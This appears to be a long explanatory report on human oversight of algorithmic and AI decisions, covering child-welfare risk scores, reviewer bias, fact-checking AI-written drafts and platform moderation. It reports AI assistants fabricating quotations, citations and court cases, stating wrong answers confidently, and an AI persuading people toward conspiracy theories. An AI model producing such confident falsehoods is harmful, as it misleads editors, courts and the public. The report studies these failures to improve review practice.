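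For more than a year, a technical fault made the tool treat some of the records it needed as zeros, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

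Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked for investigation by default, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Some of the wrongly marked families they investigated may have needed an investigation anyway.

These workers took the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the default, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They could correct the tool because they heard the allegations themselves and could open the county records, where the missing entries were still visible. They had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether someone hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

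The fault put wrong scores on individual reports, so workers' success in handling it doesn't show that they would notice scores that were consistently too high for one group.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the racial disparities in workers' decisions with those under a hypothetical policy of investigating every report with a score of 15 or more. The county later sent them better data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table uses the corrected figures and adds a stricter hypothetical policy of investigating only reports with the default label.

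| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| The tool alone, default label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The first hypothetical policy would have investigated about 58% of all children, while the workers investigated about 47%. This comparison is imperfect because investigating more children can by itself widen a gap. But the stricter policy would have investigated far fewer children than the workers did and still had a larger gap.

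The gap between groups of children in the workers' own decisions hardly changed when the tool was introduced. The workers kept the score from widening the gap, but these figures give little sign that they made their decisions more equal than before. The figures also don't show how much of any gap was unjustified, since one group of children may face more danger than another.

The new data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but in the corrected analysis it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. Accuracy is hard to measure here because the decision affects the outcome. A child is more likely to enter foster care if somebody investigates the family.

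### Information that the score left out

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to learn why workers disagreed with the tool. The workers used several kinds of information that the score lacked or, in their view, handled badly.

The first was the allegation itself. One caseworker complained that the score would not reflect even a report that a father had killed the mother in front of the children. Another described a family that the county had just investigated and cleared. When an anonymous caller repeated the same complaint, the score was high again. The researchers also saw a report about a child who was already in custody receive the maximum score of 20, though the caseworker thought a home visit would be useless.

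Workers also knew that a family that relies on public mental health services leaves entries in county databases, while one that pays for a private therapist leaves none. Most workers believed that the tool therefore scored families with a long official history too high. Black families in the county have more contact with these services on average, so discounting that history would narrow the racial gap even if workers ignored race. A supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

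One worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the study's own researchers.

Five caseworkers said they allowed for the possibility that people report Black families too readily. One cited a teenager who needed nine root canals but whose dentist had never made a report, which the caseworker attributed to the boy being white. Colleagues also discussed doubtful cases across their cubicles, which may have evened out individual prejudices.

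These explanations are plausible, but they come from interviews held three years after the period in the data, and the researchers showed workers figures about the racial gap before asking about it. Workers could also be wrong about the tool. According to the county, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The interviews also can't show how much each habit contributed to the smaller gap.

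Participants in the hiring experiment had only short résumés and recommendations, and nothing in the résumés could settle which of four similar people deserved the interview. Hotline workers, by contrast, had a phone call and years of records, and they knew how those records were created. A recruiter has the same kind of advantage if she knows that a low-scoring applicant's little-known employer is a demanding one. She has much less basis for correcting the model if she has only the information it used.

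### When the tool corrects the workers

Human judgement already showed some bias before the tool was introduced. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined nearly 80,000 reports to the same county from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The difference was still 6.4 points after adjustment for the score and for details such as the allegation and the children's ages.

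The tool's arrival reduced the raw gap by 3.3 points and the adjusted gap by 3.1, which is nearly half. Stapleton and colleagues found a smaller change, but they had only about a year and a half of data from before the tool and counted individual children, not reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that part of the overall improvement faded in later years. Two of these three researchers helped to build the tool and have financial interests in this kind of work, so independent confirmation would be useful.

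Most of the change was among the highest-risk reports, where the gap fell by 6 points, or 65%, and stayed down. Investigation was the default for most of these reports. Workers had apparently been dropping some serious reports about white children, and the default made that harder. The share of reports that workers dropped and that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Racial gaps also varied less from worker to worker.

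So on the same hotline, limits on workers' discretion seem to have reduced one bias, while their discretion curbed another. The gap would probably have widened if workers had been forced to follow every score, but it might not have narrowed if they could have ignored the tool without consequence.

A randomised trial in another US county supports the same conclusion, though it had no default. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of child-welfare workers access to a similar score for some of 4,681 families, chosen at random. Access reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without changing the overall number of investigations. Teams with the score investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and the researchers detected no resulting increase in harm. This result needs caution because only 4% of the children were Black.

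Grimon and Mills estimated the effects of letting the algorithm decide alone, since testing that policy would have been illegal and impractical. They concluded that workers with the score would probably do better than the algorithm alone on both safety and fairness. The workers seem to have protected Hispanic and low-income children from the excessive investigation that strict use of the score would have caused, while the score reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. The workers discussed each report in teams, and the benefit for fairness was greater in larger teams.

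### How overrides can add bias to a fair tool

Reviewers can also make a fair system discriminatory if they override it more readily for some people than for others. Suppose a model recommends 50 of 100 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, and a recruiter then makes these changes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the model | 50 | 50 |
| Removed by the recruiter | 5 | 10 |
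| Added by the recruiter | 10 | 5 |
| Invited to interview | 55 | 45 |

The reviewer has created a ten-point gap between the groups, although she changed 15 decisions in each. An employer that monitors only her override rate will miss this. It needs to count upward and downward changes separately for each group, and compare applicants with similar scores.

The recruiter may have a sensible reason for every change. Perhaps she knows the companies where people from group A often worked, so she can see when a low score undervalues their experience. If she has this knowledge only for group A, each override improves an individual decision but makes the overall result less fair.

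Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky courts, where judges receive a risk score and a bail recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Albright, in a 2019 working paper, found that judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black. According to Cheng and colleagues, the racial gap in final decisions was larger than the gap in the recommendations and the gap in judges' decisions before the tool was introduced. On the Allegheny hotline, overrides narrowed the racial gap.

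Part of the Kentucky gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Suppose judges in a mostly white county release 80% of low-risk defendants, as the tool recommends, while judges in a more mixed county release 60%. White defendants then benefit more from the tool, even if each judge treats defendants of all races alike. An audit of a single judge would miss this gap, and an employer would miss a similar one if it checked each recruiter separately without comparing departments.

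Reviewers can also give the same score more weight for one group than another. In Green and Chen's "disparate interactions" experiments, online participants predicted whether defendants would offend again, with or without a risk score. The score tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Participants also made worse predictions than the tool alone, even when they could see its score, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own.

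Reviewers may correct mistakes in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study from Maryland, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences. On the hotline, workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. If a hiring model's mistakes are mostly harsh for one group and mostly lenient for another, a recruiter who catches only the harsh ones will help the first group but leave the second group's advantage in place.

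Using a fair model is better than relying on reviewers to correct a biased one. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias than those made with the discriminatory one, although participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions.

### Telling reviewers that the AI may be biased

If reviewers can't see a biased pattern for themselves, an employer could show them the audit result beside each recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Forty-eight Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates based on real criminal records. They made decisions without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart that supposedly showed how biased the AI was against one ethnic group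 and which factors contributed most.

The researchers measured fairness by how much each participant's accuracy differed between groups of candidates. The average difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates was 26.6 points for people working alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. For men and women, the differences were 24.5, 17.2 and 11.0. Daish and colleagues conclude that using the charts made decisions significantly fairer than working alone did.

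But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates will often be more accurate for one group by luck. These participants were right about 60% of the time. At that accuracy, people who treat both groups alike would still show average differences of roughly 27, 19 and 14 percentage points in the three conditions by chance. The reported differences are close to those numbers or below them, so the larger number of decisions could explain the entire apparent improvement.

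The researchers say a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect of the unequal numbers, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The gap between men and women also shrank about as much as the racial gap, which is suspicious because the charts showed only ethnic bias. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

The design was also limited as a test of whether people can correct a biased AI, because participants had no actual bias to correct. The recommendations were equally favourable to every group and right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% correctly identified which group the chart showed as disadvantaged by the AI, and participants found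 the system harder to use with the chart than without it.

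## Checking AI-written text for false statements before publication

A false statement is in one respect easier to catch than a biased pattern, because an editor can often check whether a sentence is true by reading a single document, while an auditor needs hundreds of applicants to show that a model favours men. The editor can also hold the text back until she has checked it, unlike a moderator dealing with posts that are already circulating.

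Editors often read an AI-written draft without verifying it. As they read, they compare each sentence with those around it and with what they already believe, so they catch contradictions and claims that seem unlikely. But they can miss a plausible false statement however many times they read it, unless they check it against evidence outside the draft.

In the US case *Rushing v. Turner* (2026), a lawyer wrote a letter apologizing for a misquotation that opposing counsel had found in his work. He couldn't tell whether his AI software or his own copying and pasting had caused it. He explained that it "did not catch my eye during final editing" because the legal point it made was correct. His knowledge of the law would have helped him spot a wrong legal claim, but it made him more likely to read past a misquotation that stated the law correctly.

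The tone of an AI draft does little to help an editor decide what to check. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked four AI assistants questions about the news. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the journalists complained that wrong answers sounded as sure as right ones. Readers are unlikely to catch errors that a careless editor misses. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links in its answers, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

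### Errors that need different checks

Invented sources are the best-known error and the easiest to catch. An editor searches a library catalogue or court database for the title and, if it isn't there, asks where the reference came from.

That search does not catch false content attributed to a real source. In *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools* (2025), the plaintiff filed a correction after citing cases improperly. The cases in the correction existed, but the plaintiff attributed to one of them a quotation it does not contain. To catch this, someone has to look for the quoted words in the source.

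Small changes to a quotation can alter its meaning or tone. When the BBC asked the AI assistant Perplexity about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, its answer included three inaccurate quotations. Two seem to have been made up. The third changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". An editor who searched for the union leader's name and the sum of money involved would have found the right article and might have stopped there. Editors need to compare the wording with the source and check who said it. ChatGPT, for example, credited a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky.

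A draft can combine two true facts into a false sentence. A ChatGPT answer to the BBC stated that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. Both events happened, but police reopened the case while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who graded the answer called it unfair to the police. An editor who checks the two facts separately will find both correct, so linking words such as "after", "because" and "despite" need a separate check.

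An outdated statement can pass all of these checks. Microsoft's Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article that supported this, but the article was from 2006. The editor has to check the source's date and then search for newer information, since even a page from last month may already be wrong.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there is no sentence to check. Which?, a UK consumer organisation, found that Copilot described a full refund as available whenever an airline cancels or delays a flight, leaving out the conditions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a similar problem, in which several chatbots presented rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*,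 reports that chatbots can get facts right and still fail on context. An editor can catch these omissions only with information from outside the draft, such as the list of governing documents suggested earlier for the heating grant.

### Checking a public notice claim by claim

Suppose a council asks an AI system to draft a short notice about disposable vapes, and the system produces this:

> It has been illegal to buy single-use vapes since 1 June 2025. The government introduced the ban after a vape battery caused a fire at the Mill Road recycling centre in March 2025. "Residents must never put vapes in household bins," said Councillor Jane Okoro. You can take old vapes to Mill Road every day from 8am to 6pm.

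The UK ban is real, but the council, the fire and the councillor are invented for this example. The notice is well written and takes about twenty seconds to read.

The editor starts by splitting the text into claims. She treats two statements as separate claims if one could be false while the other is true. The first sentence therefore makes two claims, one about a date and one about what the law forbids. The second also makes two, stating that there was a fire and implying that it led to the ban. For each claim, she finds a source, opens it, and checks that it supports the claim and is still current.

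| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ban began on 1 June 2025 | Government guidance | Correct |
| It is illegal to buy single-use vapes | Government guidance | Wrong: the law forbids selling and supplying them |
| A vape battery caused a fire at Mill Road in March 2025 | Fire service report | Correct |
| The fire led to the ban | Government announcement | Wrong: the government set the date in 2024 |
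| Okoro said these words | Council press release | Altered: she said "Please keep vapes out of household bins" |
| Mill Road accepts old vapes | Council waste page | Correct |
| It opens every day from 8am to 6pm | Council waste page | Outdated: these are summer hours, and it now opens from 9am to 4pm and closes on Wednesdays |

Four of the seven claims are wrong, although every document the editor needed exists. Google's Gemini made the same mistake about buying when the BBC asked it about the ban. A resident who believes this false claim may think she has broken the law.

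The editor then looks for omissions. She can ask what a resident would do after reading the notice and what else they would need to know. Someone with a drawer full of old vapes might drive to Mill Road without knowing that shops that sell vapes have to take used ones back. Someone else might conclude that all vapes are now illegal, when refillable ones are still on sale. Neither point has a row in the table, so the editor would find them only by reading all the guidance.

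Her corrected version is shorter:

Since 1 June 2025 it has been illegal for shops to sell or supply single-use vapes. You can still buy refillable ones. You can return old vapes to any shop that sells vapes, or take them to Mill Road between 9am and 4pm, except on Wednesdays.

She dropped the fire and the quotation, because residents don't need them and deleting a claim is often cheaper than verifying it.

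If each claim takes four minutes, the editor needs about half an hour to check this notice. A report with 150 claims would take ten hours, so people are tempted to check a few and only read the rest. Relying on software is also risky, since the checker that Alpay and Alpay tested let through nearly all the unsupported answers. Software may still help split the text into claims and find passages likely to be relevant, as long as the editor reads those passages herself.

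### How often AI answers contain errors

The EBU and BBC study is still the largest test of AI answers about news. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers.

| Problem | Share of answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
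| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context | 14% |
| Accuracy of quotations, among the 1,053 answers that had any | 12% |

The 45% figure can include true answers that cite the wrong page, so the 20% figure is more useful to an editor worried about false statements. The 20% figure also varied little across the four assistants, from 18% to 22%. Significant sourcing problems varied much more, appearing in 72% of Gemini's answers but in no more than 24% of any other assistant's.

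The study has some weaknesses. The graders worked for the broadcasters whose journalism the assistants used, and the EBU and BBC want more control over that use. The questions also asked each assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than usual. The topics differed greatly in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

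The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. Among the AI answers in the BBC's own samples, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. By a rough calculation, a fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between the two rounds, so the comparison is imperfect.

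Better models have since replaced these assistants, and the newer tests don't give a figure comparable to the 20%. Full Fact repeatedly asked leading chatbots 22 questions over ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated information as current. The Open Data Institute, a UK research organisation, compared chatbot answers about public services with official government sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many were correct, but quality varied on specialised topics and the models rarely responded that they didn't know. This is worrying for an agency because its notices often deal with specialised rules.

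AI products built for professionals also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Summarizing a document given to the model may be safer, but the Home Office still had to screen out some of its AI summaries of asylum interviews.

A low error rate per claim can produce a high error rate per text. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with the same independent chance *p* of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is

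1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

If an AI-written answer makes ten claims and errors are independent, an error rate of only about 2.2% per claim gives the answer a 20% chance of containing at least one error. An editor checking such answers would find nearly 98 in 100 claims correct, which may discourage her from looking up the next one. If an answer contains one error and she looks up three of its ten claims, she has a 30% chance of picking the false one. Errors probably cluster in practice, so a mistake in one claim is a good reason to check its neighbours.

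### Checks that failed and checks that nobody ran

When a false statement reaches the public, the organisation usually says that its safeguards should have prevented it. The remedy depends on whether a reviewer missed the error or nobody checked the text. Better training or more time might help a reviewer catch such errors, but if nobody checked, the organisation has to stop unchecked text from going out.

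On 9 April 2026, the US law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. Nine days later, Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, told the judge in a letter that the motion contained AI hallucinations (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). According to the letter, lawyers had to complete two training modules before using AI, and the firm's rules required them to check everything it produced. Dietderich wrote that nobody had followed those rules in preparing the motion. The firm's general review of legal citations also "did not identify" the AI's errors or several apparently manual ones.

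So the lawyers skipped the first check, and the second seems to have failed. But Dietderich didn't explain what the citation reviewers had done, and they may have checked only the format. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the errors.

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections, many of which concern real cases. In one paragraph, the firm replaced a 2014 decision in a bankruptcy with a 2016 decision in the same bankruptcy, and turned a supposed quotation into a paraphrase. Searching for the case name would not have revealed these errors. Joe Patrice, who wrote the article, argues that people edit more lightly when software has produced the whole draft. That is plausible, but the letter provides no evidence for it.

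Reporters also made mistakes about the letter. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the letter accurately but attributes the words to Martin Glenn, the judge who received it. There is no sign that AI wrote the article. An editor who checked only the wording of the quotations would have missed the error.

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. Grassley (2025), a US senator, listed these errors in a letter to him. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, and that it was docketed without the citation check and several levels of review that drafts in his chambers normally go through. Neals, another federal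 judge, gave a very similar explanation for an opinion docketed three weeks earlier. If the judges' own accounts are right, a publishing system that accepts only the exact text someone has approved would have stopped both documents.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff print the cited cases and attach them. The printouts would help the clerk catch an invented case or a false quotation from a real one, but not most of the errors in the July order, which concerned the parties and the evidence. To catch those, the clerk also needs to check the draft against the case file. Small errors are easy to miss, and Wingate's own letter about accuracy twice gives the case number as 21-cv-417, although the case is from 2025 and its number begins with 25.

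In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list without checking it, and ten of the fifteen recommended books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to write the list for King Features, a company that supplies newspapers with ready-made supplements. A representative of the paper's owner told the news site 404 Media that the paper's editors did not usually review such supplements because they assumed the supplier had an editorial process.

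The consulting firm Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a university researcher, flagged the problem after noticing a book credited to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. In the corrected report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. Rudge was suspicious because he knew the people in the field. A general editor would not know them, but could have found the same error by looking up every reference.

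Outsiders found the errors in all of these cases, so the cases don't show how often internal checks succeed. When a colleague catches an invented citation before the deadline, no one reports it to the judge. Suppose one firm's drafts contain 10 such errors and its reviewers catch none, while another's contain 1,000 and its reviewers catch 990. The public sees ten errors from each firm and can't tell that the second firm's reviewers caught 99% of theirs.

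The large collections of court cases don't include how many filings people prepared with AI or how many errors they caught. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, based on a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Most involve people representing themselves, who often have no colleague to review their work. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he doesn't track all fake citations. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British count that reached 100 in October and includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. A firm could measure its own detection rate by planting errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers find, or at least record what they correct before anything goes out.

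### Verifying claims with AI help

Because checking takes so long, editors will want to use AI for that too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report an early experiment on this, in which 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. Some read passages from a search system, some read a language model's explanation of why the claim was true or false, and some read both.

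People with the explanations were about as accurate as people with the search results, and they worked faster. But they relied too heavily on the explanations when these were wrong. Seeing both was no better than seeing the search results alone. Si and colleagues also tried showing an argument for each side. This made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but they did no better than people who had only the search results.

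An editor checking an AI draft is looking for the AI's mistakes, and average accuracy doesn't show how well a method catches them. If two methods are equally accurate overall, the one that does worse when the AI is wrong must do better when the AI is right. If the same model wrote the draft and the explanation, the explanation may well justify the draft's mistakes.

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the DeepMind study of AI-written sentences had similar results. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI fact-checker when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. People trusted it more appropriately, and overall accuracy was highest, when they saw only the search results and evidence it had gathered.

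Agarwal and colleagues found that participants who saw GPT-4o's estimate as well as a Google link did slightly better than those with only the link, though no better than the AI alone. This result is hard to compare directly with that of the earlier experiment, because these participants could ignore the search link, while the earlier ones had the passages in front of them.

How convincing an explanation feels is a poor guide to whether it is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI shifted beliefs substantially in both directions, and people found it more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed that effect. The participants were talking with an AI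 rather than checking a text against sources, so the study does not measure how often an editor would accept a false claim.

In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots challenged false claims more often than the search engines did (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). This favours using a chatbot as a first check on a well-known falsehood. However, Full Fact (2026) found in the same month that several models repeated false claims from the internet even after it had published fact checks of them.

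Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots in NPR's test. An editor who searches for a claim to check it may therefore read only another AI-written answer, so she has to scroll past the summary and open the source.

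## Human review of misinformation on online platforms

On social media platforms, human review mostly means deciding what to do about false statements that people are already sharing.

### From a classifier score to an appeal

Suppose a woman in Bratislava posts a video of a closed clinic. She writes in Slovak that the clinic shut because a vaccine killed three patients. A classifier, software that sorts content into categories, gives the post a score of 0.7 for breaking the platform's misinformation rules. The platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a queue for human moderators, and leave the rest alone unless users report them. Her post joins the queue, where moderators usually review fast-spreading posts first.

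A moderator decides whether a post breaks the platform's written policy and then leaves it up, labels it, limits its reach or removes it. Many false statements don't break the policy. If the moderator removes the post, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the platform to tell the person who posted it why. That person can appeal to the platform, and can also go to an independent dispute body or a court. A user who reported the post has similar options if the moderator leaves it up.

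Moderators have very little time to review each post. If a platform received a million posts a day and 1,000 of them broke its misinformation rules, a classifier that flagged 80% of those and only 2% of the rest would flag 800 bad posts and about 20,000 acceptable ones. Reviewing each flagged post for one minute would keep about 50 moderators busy for a seven-hour day, and only about one in 26 of those posts would break the rules. A minute may be enough to recognise a familiar hoax, but not to check a medical claim by phoning a clinic.

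Speakers of smaller languages get less protection. The Slovak association digiQ complained to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, about posts that platforms had left up. Most of the posts contained hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases where it reviewed the content. Filters that miss hate speech in Slovak will probably also miss misinformation in Slovak, such as rumours about vaccines.

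Moderators also lack context. Someone who repeats the clinic rumour to mock it may look like someone spreading it if the moderator sees the post without the conversation around it. In another case from the centre, a TikTok video showed a newsreader talking about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. Somebody had added an artificial voice and matched the newsreader's lips to it. A moderator needs to know what the original broadcast said to understand how the video misleads people. The centre decided the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April 2026.

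### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The notice may give the woman in Bratislava little to argue against. The platform must explain its decision in terms "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the law sets no benchmark for this. Most explanations that platforms submit to the EU's public database cite only a violation of the platform's terms. She can't tell from such a notice whether the moderator doubted the deaths, the link to the vaccine or the location of the clinic.

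Even so, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users have appealed through the platforms' own procedures since the DSA took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These appeals cover every kind of content and account, from nudity to fraud.

The 30% reversal rate covers only appealed decisions, and it can't be used as the error rate for all decisions because people don't appeal at random. Say a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. If 20% of the wrongly treated users appeal and only 2% of the others do, the platform receives 100 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. A perfect appeal reviewer would reverse 34% of the appealed decisions, although the original error rate was 5%. The other 400 wrong removals would stand because nobody appealed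 them.

Independent dispute bodies report higher reversal rates, but their figures need careful interpretation. Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. It reviewed the content in 2,907 of these and disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these default rulings as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, even though nobody examined whether the platform had been wrong in those cases.

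The centre disagreed with platforms less often about misinformation than about other content. When platforms had left up posts that users reported as misinformation, it disagreed in 96 of the 310 cases it reviewed, or 31%, compared with 70% for hate speech. It also upheld all 12 of the misinformation removals it reviewed. Platforms may handle misinformation better, or users may bring weaker cases. The centre judges whether a decision fits the platform's own policies, which can allow false posts.

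Some complainants choose their cases systematically. After a Champions League match in March 2026, one organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. The centre had reviewed 20 of them and disagreed with Meta, Instagram's owner, in every one. Campaigns like this can expose a serious gap in moderation, but they make the overall reversal rate depend on who is campaigning.

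Platforms don't have to follow a dispute body's ruling, so it may not correct anything. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a German dispute body where some of them work. TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

### Professional fact-checking with AI

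Fact-checkers investigate whether a claim is true and publish their reasons, which takes far longer than moderating a post. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that during the 2022 US midterm elections, the median professional fact-check appeared four days after a false story first surfaced. AI can shorten several steps of fact-checking.

The first step is finding claims worth checking. Software transcribes broadcasts, scans posts and picks out statements that evidence could confirm or refute, such as "a vaccine killed three patients at this clinic", while leaving out expressions of feeling such as "vaccines frighten me". An editor then chooses which claims to check based on how far each has spread and what harm it could do. The software can help estimate the spread, but it may take an editor who knows the area to realise that the clinic is the only one in the district.

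Next, software compares the claim with the organisation's earlier fact-checks. It usually converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences that have similar meanings. This can save a lot of work, since the same rumour often comes back with a new town or date. But "the vaccine killed three patients" and "the vaccine did not kill three patients" can also get very similar numbers. If nobody checks the match, a platform may put a false-information label on a post that corrects the rumour.

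If a claim is new, a language model can search for evidence and draft an article, but a human fact-checker still has to make phone calls, read the sources and decide on the verdict. Fact-checkers should probably look at the evidence before the model's conclusion, because people in a DeepMind study relied too much on an AI fact-checker when they saw its verdict.

### Where Meta's programmes stand

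Meta used to pay independent organisations in the United States to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it labelled the posts they found false. In 2025 it replaced that programme with Community Notes, a system that X (formerly Twitter) had developed, in which users write corrections and other users rate them.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the public can't see the notes during the test and that professional fact-checking continues there for now. Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation, has urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside them, according to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*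 (The Straits Times, 2026).

Meta reports that its US Community Notes programme has 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this amounts to 0.036 published notes per contributor. Meta's figures don't show how many misleading posts never got a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked and found notes on only 3% of them. Volunteers may have corrected other posts that the website did not check.

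Community notes also depend on professional fact-checking. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, lists Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP Fact Check among the sources that AI note writers on X typically cite. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, human and AI note writers may have fewer fact-checks to cite.

### How Community Notes chooses what to display

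On X, a contributor writes a short note explaining why a post is misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Software recalculates the notes' scores every hour. If a note scores high enough, it appears under the post for everyone. The note's status can still change for two weeks after it is written.

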